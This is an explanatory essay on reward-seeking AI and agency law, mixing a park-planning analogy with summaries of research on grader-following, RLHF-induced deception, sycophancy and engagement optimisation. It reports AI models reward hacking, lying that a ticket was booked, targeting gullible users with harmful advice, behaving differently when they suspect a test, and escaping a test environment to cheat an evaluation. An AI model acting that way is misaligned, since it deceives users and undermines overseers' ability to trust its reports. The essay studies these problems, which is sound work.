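A promise of 700 votes works only if the system believes it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training the belief into the model. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models follow their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers in training, or the people they are meant to serve. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the grader rewards and what users or OpenAI's leaders prefer. They then trained the model on these documents and observed its behaviour on ordinary tasks.

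Their first attempts changed only what the model believed about one party. This didn't work, because the models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may adopt it because it concludes that users like it too. So they trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and in the other copy the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

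gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

If the park system proposed the woodland 90% of the time when the city's scorer favoured it and residents favoured the plaza, but only 20% of the time when they swapped preferences, the gap would be 70 percentage points in favour of the scorer. A system that followed residents would have a negative gap. (For comparisons across many tasks, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, since a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.)

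The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders). On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to unreleased versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking its promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This suggests that as training went on, the model's honesty depended more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

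Another experiment used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The original model shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86.

The results apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tried, most of which involved programming. Some models rarely mentioned the new belief while working, so a small gap may mean that the training failed to change the model's beliefs, not that the model ignores its grader. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

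Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the remedy from CoinRun would work here. Developers can teach an agent to go for the coin by moving the coin around, because an agent that just runs to the right will then miss the reward. But a model that optimises for its score will learn what each new test rewards and do well on all of them. If the city started scoring the park system on residents' views after a year, a system that had always optimised only for its score would start optimising for those views.

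### When the model suspects a test

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into models partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In their examples of this, one model decided to follow users because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another took the grader's stated preference for a trap and did what OpenAI's leaders wanted. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is.

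The same could happen in the park. If the vote-maximiser suspects that the city will replace any system that ignores residents, it will propose the woodland even when the plaza scores 701. The city guaranteed only today's votes, but the system suspects that its proposal also affects whether it will still be in use to win votes next year. The inequality gives the right answer if we include those later votes, but the city can't include them unless it knows that the system expects them.

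*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by giving AI agents tasks that resemble ordinary work, rather than asking them to imagine a story or play a character. Each task has matched versions that differ in one feature, such as whether anyone is monitoring the agent, how clear its instructions are, or whether it has permission to do something. The study also records when an agent mentions that it might be in a test. The city could do something similar by asking its system to plan several ordinary parks and checking the leaflets for only some of them.

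A model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues also searched their own models' output for doubts about the false documents and found no clear cases, but this search would miss a model that recognised the documents as false without saying so.

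## What do AI systems trained on votes and ratings do?

A city that can't run these tests on its own park system can still learn from other systems. Researchers have trained language models on simulated votes, thumbs-up clicks and human judgements, and companies have used similar methods on products with millions of users. The most informative cases also measure something besides the ratings, such as whether the answers were true.

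### Campaigning for simulated voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign statements for congressional candidates. Each model read a candidate's biography and wrote two statements. Twenty simulated voters, each played by another language model given its own life story, commented on both statements and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to make the winning statement more likely. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

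El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new candidates. The table shows how often simulated voters chose the trained model's statement over the original model's, and how many statements GPT-4o, acting as a checker, flagged.

| Model and training | Contests won | Disinformation, before and after | Populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, votes only | 52.4% | 5.7%, 7.0% | 26.7%, 30.0% |
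| Qwen, votes and comments | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Llama, votes only | 54.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 24.5% |
| Llama, votes and comments | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 25.0% |

The models won more votes and made more false claims, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. The changes are small. For Llama, the increase in disinformation comes to about 14 extra statements in 1,024, and the checker's own results often varied by half a point or more between runs. But all four trained models got worse, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The paper's abstract puts a 4.9% gain in votes next to a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but those figures come from different models. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2% more disinformation.)

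El and Zou also count populist language as a harm, which is debatable here because a voter may sincerely want a populist. An invented fact is a better match for the false lake, because it wins votes by misrepresenting the candidate.

The pattern was less regular in two other tasks. After training on simulated shoppers' choices and comments, Llama won 55.9% of contests between sales pitches, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. One pitch in the experiment praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. Training on choices alone barely made Qwen's pitches more successful, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In social media posts about news stories, training on choices and comments made both models' posts more popular. It raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% but reduced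 Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist language still increased, but disinformation in the election task didn't change on average.

Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the pitches persuade people, but the test couldn't show whether buyers would have liked the products, because participants never saw them.

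These results don't show whether the trained models aim to win votes. The training strengthened whatever the winning statements had in common, and a model could pick up a combative style that way without having any internal representation of voters. One way to find out would be to tell a trained model that its candidate is running unopposed. If it had been inventing facts to win, it would have no reason to continue, but if it had only learned a style, it would probably keep inventing them.

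### Users who are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example of a system that gets a good rating without giving people what they want. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant lied that it had booked the ticket, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The user's preference is clear because she asked for a ticket, but she gave a thumbs-up without getting one.

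The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped inventing bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

In another task, users told the assistant about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the trained assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from details in their background, and it did this even when the researchers didn't tell it that these users were gullible.

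A city would find this kind of targeting hard to catch. If the park system sent leaflets with the false lake only to the 2% of residents who would fall for it, an official who read 50 leaflets at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the false ones. Standard tests may not help either. When Williams and colleagues tested for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the model's scores on these tests.

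The targeting is better evidence of the model's aim than a general decline in quality would be. When the researchers gave the same user different character traits, the advice changed. An assistant that aimed to help people might also treat a gullible user differently, but it would be more careful with her.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often planned to deceive her, supposedly for her own benefit. Somebody who read only this reasoning might think the model was misguided but trying to help, and miss that its advice depended on who would reward it. Williams and colleagues also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Højmark and colleagues' method of training in opposite beliefs doesn't rely on such reasoning.

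Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the vulnerable ones would rate each kind of advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

### Convincing the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges and tasks with known right answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

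| Task and source of reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model made from public votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. When the trained models were wrong, they defended their answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The researchers also tried a detector that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code.

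Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more right answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the other models more misleading.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the experiment, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500, which made roughly 87% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. With no way to find or check the right answer, the model could only become more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained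 model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the experiments with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. The reward model in this version came from public votes on chatbots. Training with it raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, although accuracy played no part in the training.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. When they cut the stories short again for the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information intentionally, since real evaluators also work with incomplete information. The original evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they could consult the passage.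 That is still a worrying result about people, but a developer who gave a model the whole story might never produce a model like the one they judged.

Once the corrected model could read the story, giving the right answer became a good way to earn reward, so its better accuracy doesn't show that it aimed at the truth. Similarly, a park system that has never seen the drainage plans can only improve its leaflet. If the city gives it the plans, it may improve the park as well, while still maximising votes.

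### Why flattery wins ratings

People often give sycophantic answers better ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones, in which people rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who talked to an objective version of a model rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. This may be partly because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic.

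In the same study, the objective version seemed more likely than the ordinary version to make people less confident in their opinions, which could lead them to rate honesty lower. The odds were about five times as high, but that estimate is very uncertain, and the overall test for changes in confidence fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, some people gave lower ratings to a conversation that had corrected their overconfidence.

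People seem to dislike flattery when it becomes obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated the quality of answers about personal and work conflicts. The answers ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or supportive ones, then fell for the two most flattering kinds. A system that maximised these ratings would be warm and mildly agreeable, which is harder to notice than constant praise.

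Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions that connect preference data to a tilt in the reward and then to a drift in the model's behaviour. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over a candid one 55% of the time. With β = 1, the standard formula for training reward models turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If developers penalise drift, measured by KL divergence, with a setting of λ, the reward is highest when

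new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(gap/λ)

At λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with users by about 7.4. A model that agreed in 20% of its answers would then agree in 65%, even though raters preferred the candid answer almost half the time.

Some of this agreement may be what people want. Somebody whose dog has just died may want comfort, and a system that provides it is following her preference. But a user who asks whether her business plan is sound wants an accurate answer, and she rates the response long before she opens the business and can see whether it was right. Ratings can also miss harms outside the conversation, because users are scoring only the answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examines one such harm, which is to how people get on with each other.

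OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how a company's checks can miss flattery. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it says are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users before launch wasn't an independent check, because OpenAI counts the same kind of clicks in such trials, and a model trained partly to win them will tend to do well. OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but it had no launch test for sycophancy.

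OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its longer account doesn't include results for the same model trained without the clicks, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta published such a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so about once in every 1,000 replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

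| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of causal Goodhart. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, but saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept replying with farewells. For every 100,000 replies, that version received 28 extra hearts and produced about 2,080 extra replies containing "bye".

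Hearts had seemed a good indicator before Meta trained on them. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. Across ten earlier versions, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95. Training did increase the number of hearts, as predicted, but it weakened the link between hearts and the helpfulness that developers also wanted.

The helpfulness score is only an indicator, because it comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Some of the extra hearts may also have been deserved, because the chatbot became more cheerful and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where many people probably want cheerfulness.

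Another Meta project had better results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers removed many pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward those features. They used predictions of users' thumbs-up clicks only to choose training examples, because they found user data too noisy to be the main reward.

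Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The model also followed characters' instructions in 84.8% of cases, up from 59.2%. The team had also asked annotators to test the characters and rewrite replies that broke the instructions, so this second improvement wasn't a by-product of maximising engagement. Still, it shows that a system can get better at holding people's attention while also doing more of what they asked. The engagement figures alone wouldn't have shown this, because people can regret spending a lot of time on something.

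### Public votes on chatbots

Developers also compete for votes in public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes voting on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site combines these votes into a score for each model, on a scale like the one used for chess players. Hiding the names prevents people from choosing a model because of its brand, but developers can still fit a model too closely to the kinds of question and answer that do well on the site.

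*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a small group of companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that on the chess scale means winning about 64% of contests. Experiments on the real site also found an advantage, even when the versions were identical and the gain could only have been luck. Companies could therefore benefit from regressional Goodhart without improving their models.

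LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed the analysis, saying that it invited every developer to submit models for testing and that it wasn't unfair to the others if one chose to submit more. This is a better response to the complaint about favouritism than to the one about inaccurate scores. If every developer published the best of ten scores, nobody would have an advantage, but the scores would still be too high on average.

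The votes can still contain useful information. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes led to more correct answers about stories the voters had never read.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media algorithms usually optimise for engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether Twitter's engagement-based algorithm gave users what they said they wanted. They compared the tweets it selected with those users would have seen with the newest tweets first. The algorithm showed people more emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

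People engage with posts for very different reasons, so their engagement isn't necessarily a better guide to what they want than their answers to a survey. A resident who writes a furious reply to a false post about the park may want the post taken down, but an algorithm that counts her reply as a vote in favour will show her more posts like it. The audit is therefore good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want to see, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm represents users' wishes without acting on them or has only learned what gets replies.

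Milli and colleagues also examined the effects of ranking tweets by what users said they preferred. People would see less angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly more that agreed with their existing views. If the city interviewed residents instead of counting votes, its system might likewise learn to send supporters of the woodland only good news about it.

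## Does agency law treat hitting a metric as serving the principal?

Suppose the city gives the park job to a human consultant instead of an AI system and tells her to "get the most votes". She draws the plaza with its false lake and wins 700 approvals. When the city finds out about the lake and complains, she says she did what it asked. Judges have heard similar arguments from brokers, employees and lawyers for centuries, and their decisions make up the common law of agency. The usual summary of the American rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow, though they don't have to.

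### Who the principal is

Under section 1.01, an agency relationship exists when one person, the principal, shows that she agrees to another person, the agent, acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The agent is then a fiduciary, meaning she has a legal duty to act loyally for the principal within the scope of the job.

The city is clearly the consultant's principal. It hired her, it can give her orders, and under section 3.10 it can end her authority at any time by telling her so, even if it promised not to. A company that hired her to win customers' votes for a new phone would be her principal for the same reasons.

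The residents who answered the poll aren't the consultant's principals, because they didn't ask the consultant to act for them and can't tell the consultant what to do next. Several people can appoint one agent as *coprincipals*, as three neighbours might if they hired a lawyer to negotiate with the city over the lot, but nobody who answered the poll appointed the consultant.

Even electing someone doesn't necessarily make you their principal. Shareholders elect a company's directors, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) notes that, according to the Restatement's introduction, their relationship is not "true agency". Economists use "principal" more broadly, so an economist could call the residents principals without contradicting a lawyer.

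The consultant therefore owes her duties as an agent to the city. If she deceives the residents, they may have a claim against her for fraud, but they can't claim that she was disloyal as their agent.

### How to read "get the most votes"

An agent has *actual authority* to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes her to do it. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, extends this to whatever she needs to do to achieve the principal's objectives, as she reasonably understands them. In the casebook's example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

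An agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction has to follow that meaning. Otherwise, she has to interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and her duty of loyalty. She also has to infer the principal's objectives from what it has said and the circumstances in which it hired her.

In another of the casebook's examples, Pat, a photographer, lets a business manager, Anne, sign and deposit cheques from publishers. Anne understands from Pat that she may not enter into any other agreement on Pat's behalf. A magazine sends a cheque with a line printed on the back, under which anyone who signs it gives up all claims against the magazine. Anne signs the cheque. She has authority to sign cheques, but under section 2.02 she has no actual authority to give up Pat's claims, because she doesn't understand her instructions to allow this.

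The consultant's instruction works in the same way. Suppose the council promised a park that residents would enjoy when it announced the project, and budgeted no money for a lake. A reasonable consultant would conclude that the council wanted votes as a guide to what residents would like. She may commission beautiful drawings, knock on doors and remind people to vote. She would exceed her authority by drawing a lake, even if it helped her hit her target, because it does nothing to give residents a park they enjoy.

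Inverse reward design also treats a written target as evidence of what its author wanted. It calculates the probability of each possible aim, whereas a judge asks what a reasonable person would have understood.

In a passage Kolt quotes from *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities in her instructions to benefit herself or a third party, unless the principal consents. On this view, an ambiguous instruction would not entitle the consultant to choose the reading that paid her best. If the city pays her a bonus for each vote, that bonus is a reason to be suspicious of her literal reading.

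Some cases are still hard. Architects often draw young trees as they will look 30 years after planting, and a reasonable person might think the city would accept that. Kolt notes that an agent sometimes has a duty to ask what the principal wants. But questions take up the principal's time, and a city that had to approve every tree would gain little by hiring a consultant.

Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends, even if nobody withdraws it, once she should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to what she is doing. If the consultant reads in the newspaper that a gas main runs under the plaza site, she can't keep promoting the plaza just because nobody has told her to stop.

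### When the city wants only the number

Now suppose the council wants only an impressive vote to report in its newsletter, and the consultant knows this. The meaning she knows the city intends takes priority, so "get the most votes" means only that, and she serves her principal by maximising votes. Agency law doesn't require a principal's aims to be sensible or kind, so you can hire a broker to buy a painting you hate.

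Her duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, though. If the false leaflet amounts to fraud, the city's wishes don't excuse it.

It must also be the city that wants only the number. A councillor may tell her over lunch that he needs a big vote to help him get re-elected, but he too is acting for the city, and his private aim isn't the city's. She has no duty to follow his orders unless the city has put him in charge of instructing her. Even then, she has good reason to doubt that he is speaking for the city when he says this.

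Under section 8.06, a principal can also consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. For the consent to be valid, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that she knows, or should know, would affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the job. If the mayor approves the leaflet without knowing that the budget has no money for a lake, her approval doesn't protect the consultant. A contract term telling the consultant to do whatever it takes would probably be too vague to count as consent.

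### Loyalty, obedience and disclosure

Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Other sections forbid particular kinds of disloyalty. She may not use her position to get a material benefit from a third party, act for the other side in the same transaction, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for her own purposes. So if the developer pays the consultant $5,000 to favour the plaza, she breaches her duty even if the plaza is the best plan. A bonus from the city for each vote doesn't break the rule about third parties, although it may tempt her to draw the lake. (Lawyers disagree about whether loyalty also requires the right motive.)

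Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within her authority and obey lawful instructions. Suppose the city has told her to propose whichever plan wins the trial poll, and the plaza wins after the developer mails out his misleading picture. The estimator would propose the woodland anyway. A human agent who did the same would be substituting her own decision for the city's.

But she can't keep quiet about the mailing either. Section 8.11, which Kolt quotes, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to share with the principal any facts that the agent knows it would want, or that are material to the agent's duties. She should tell the city about the mailing and let it decide whether to poll residents again. The city would make that decision, as it does with the order-taker, but with the information that the estimator would have used.

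An agent who cares only about votes has a reason to neglect this duty of disclosure, because a city that knows why people voted for the plaza may discount their votes. Kolt adds that agents must disclose their own breaches and bear the burden of showing that they disclosed enough.

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to the consultant if the city hadn't consented to anything in advance.

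| What the consultant does | The city wants a park people like | The city wants only votes, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Draws an attractive, accurate picture | Serves the city | Serves the city |
| Draws the false lake | Exceeds her authority | Serves the city, if the leaflet is lawful |
| Doesn't tell the city that the lake won the votes | Breaches her duty to disclose | Breaches it only if the city would still want to know |
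| Takes the developer's money to favour the plaza | Disloyal | Disloyal |

### The accounts at Wells Fargo

Employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, hit their sales targets in ways that badly harmed customers. The bank wanted its customers to use more of its products, and at one time aimed to sell eight to each household. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the bank spent years pressing employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, and thousands of them responded by providing millions of accounts or products to customers under false pretences or without consent. According to the bank's agreement with the Department, employees often created false records and used customers' identities without permission.

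In 2016, an analysis for the bank identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. A wider review the following year raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts. The bank paid $185 million in penalties to federal regulators and Los Angeles in 2016, and in February 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion. The 2020 settlement included a three-year agreement to defer prosecution, in which the bank admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The settlement also resolved civil claims, and $500 million of the $3 billion was for investors who had lost money.

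The number of accounts was a reasonable indicator of the bank's business as long as employees opened accounts only for people who asked for them. An account that its owner doesn't know about raises the total but brings in very little business.

The customers suffered most directly. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo to Pay $3B to DOJ, SEC Over Fake Accounts* (2020) reports that the bank admitted collecting millions of dollars in fees and interest to which it wasn't entitled, damaging customers' credit ratings and misusing their personal information. But the customers weren't the employees' principals, because the bank controlled how the employees did their jobs. A customer can make the bank her agent for a particular task, such as paying a bill, but these customers hadn't asked anyone to open the accounts. The employees committed fraud against them, which is just as wrong between strangers as between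 an agent and a principal.

It is less clear whether the employees also failed the bank, but no reasonable person would read a sales target as permission to forge a signature. The false records also hid from the bank how much real business it was doing, and the scandal cost it billions.

On the other hand, The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* (2020) reports that bank leaders knew of the misconduct, including the crimes. An agent's authority depends on what the principal does as well as what it says. An employee whose manager knew about the false accounts and still demanded higher totals could argue that he understood what the bank wanted.

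This argument doesn't excuse him, since nobody has a duty to obey an unlawful order. But it makes it harder for the bank to claim that its junior employees betrayed it. The managers were the bank's agents too, and by tolerating the false accounts they probably failed it more seriously than the people who opened them.

The bank couldn't avoid responsibility to its customers by blaming disloyal employees. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act is outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. Opening accounts at the bank's branches to meet the bank's targets doesn't easily fit that description.

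The false accounts also misled investors who relied on the number of products per household, which the bank had promoted to them as a sign of its success.

### Can a program be an agent?

If the city replaces the consultant with an AI system, the system doesn't legally become the city's agent. The Restatement's commentary, as Kolt quotes it, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so they can't be principals or agents. On this view, the system is only the city's tool, so the false lake isn't an act of disloyalty on its part.

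One argument for this position is that an agent has to consent to the role, which a program can't legally do. On the practical side, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that software isn't a legal person and has no assets, so there would be no point in winning a lawsuit against it.

The Restatement qualifies its position with the words "at present", and some scholars think it is already out of date. Kolt cites John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if someone uses it in the same way. Matthew Scherer adds that agency law already allows for agents who use their own intelligence and sometimes go against their instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the case for applying agency law to a system grows stronger as the system becomes more autonomous.

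Simon Chesterman objects that this would fail in the cases that matter most. A principal isn't liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, unless the principal made it look as though the agent had that authority. If the park system were an agent, the city could argue that the system had exceeded its authority by drawing the lake, and residents might be able to sue only the program, which has no money. The city can't use that defence if the system is only a tool, which seems a good reason, at least for the residents, to keep calling it one.

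Scholars can still use agency law as a model for how AI systems should behave, which is what Kolt does.

### Incentives and monitoring

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise. The system might make the money by unethical methods, which are harder to measure than profit. Kolt suggests giving such systems a general duty of loyalty and training them to be uncertain about their users' goals, as in assistance games.

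People who hire human agents usually also rely on incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may work badly on AI systems. A bonus or a fine works on people because they care about money. A program could in theory have its own money to care about, but Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflicts of interest agency law tries to solve. Kolt also thinks AI systems often do harm because they lack competence, not motivation, and incentives don't help with a lack of competence.

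This needs some qualification for systems trained on ratings. Training changes behaviour very effectively, even though it isn't a wage. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to lie about tickets because simulated users rewarded it for lying. The reward produced more of what it measured, as the sales targets did at Wells Fargo.

Some recent failures don't look like incompetence either. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat in an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in August 2026 that the models seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. On either account, the models were skilled enough to break into another company's systems,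 and they did so because of a test score.

Monitoring has different limits. Principals often hire agents for skills they lack themselves, so they can't easily judge the work. AI systems make monitoring harder because they may act too fast, and for too many people at once, for anyone to follow. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors, but these could fail in the same ways. Monitoring only identifies problems, so someone still has to prevent or punish them.

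### Whose side is the system on?

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that computer scientists have studied an agent's authority a lot but its loyalty too little. The paper compares the incomplete objectives that developers give AI systems to the incomplete instructions that people give human agents. Suppose you tell an assistant to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. She can choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if she reasonably doubts the post will arrive on time. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. AI developers handle such gaps by training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai think this works fairly well.

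Hitting a metric doesn't ensure loyalty. In one example, a user asks an AI shopping assistant to buy something for less than $500. The assistant finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with that seller. The purchase meets the user's target, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

The company can arrange this through the system prompt, which contains instructions to the model that the user usually doesn't see. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 required models to put platform and developer instructions ahead of the user's. They also observe that banks can often reverse a purchase when an AI system buys the wrong thing. A reversal won't help a user who doesn't know there was a cheaper offer.

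Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI systems to be loyal to their users, and to tell third parties whom they represent. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, think that loyalty needs to be a legal duty for the companies that develop and run the systems. They doubt that judges would impose one under the existing law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and users don't control these companies. They therefore want Congress to pass a law with at least four requirements:

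- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the system's decisions.
- They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use the data that the system collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
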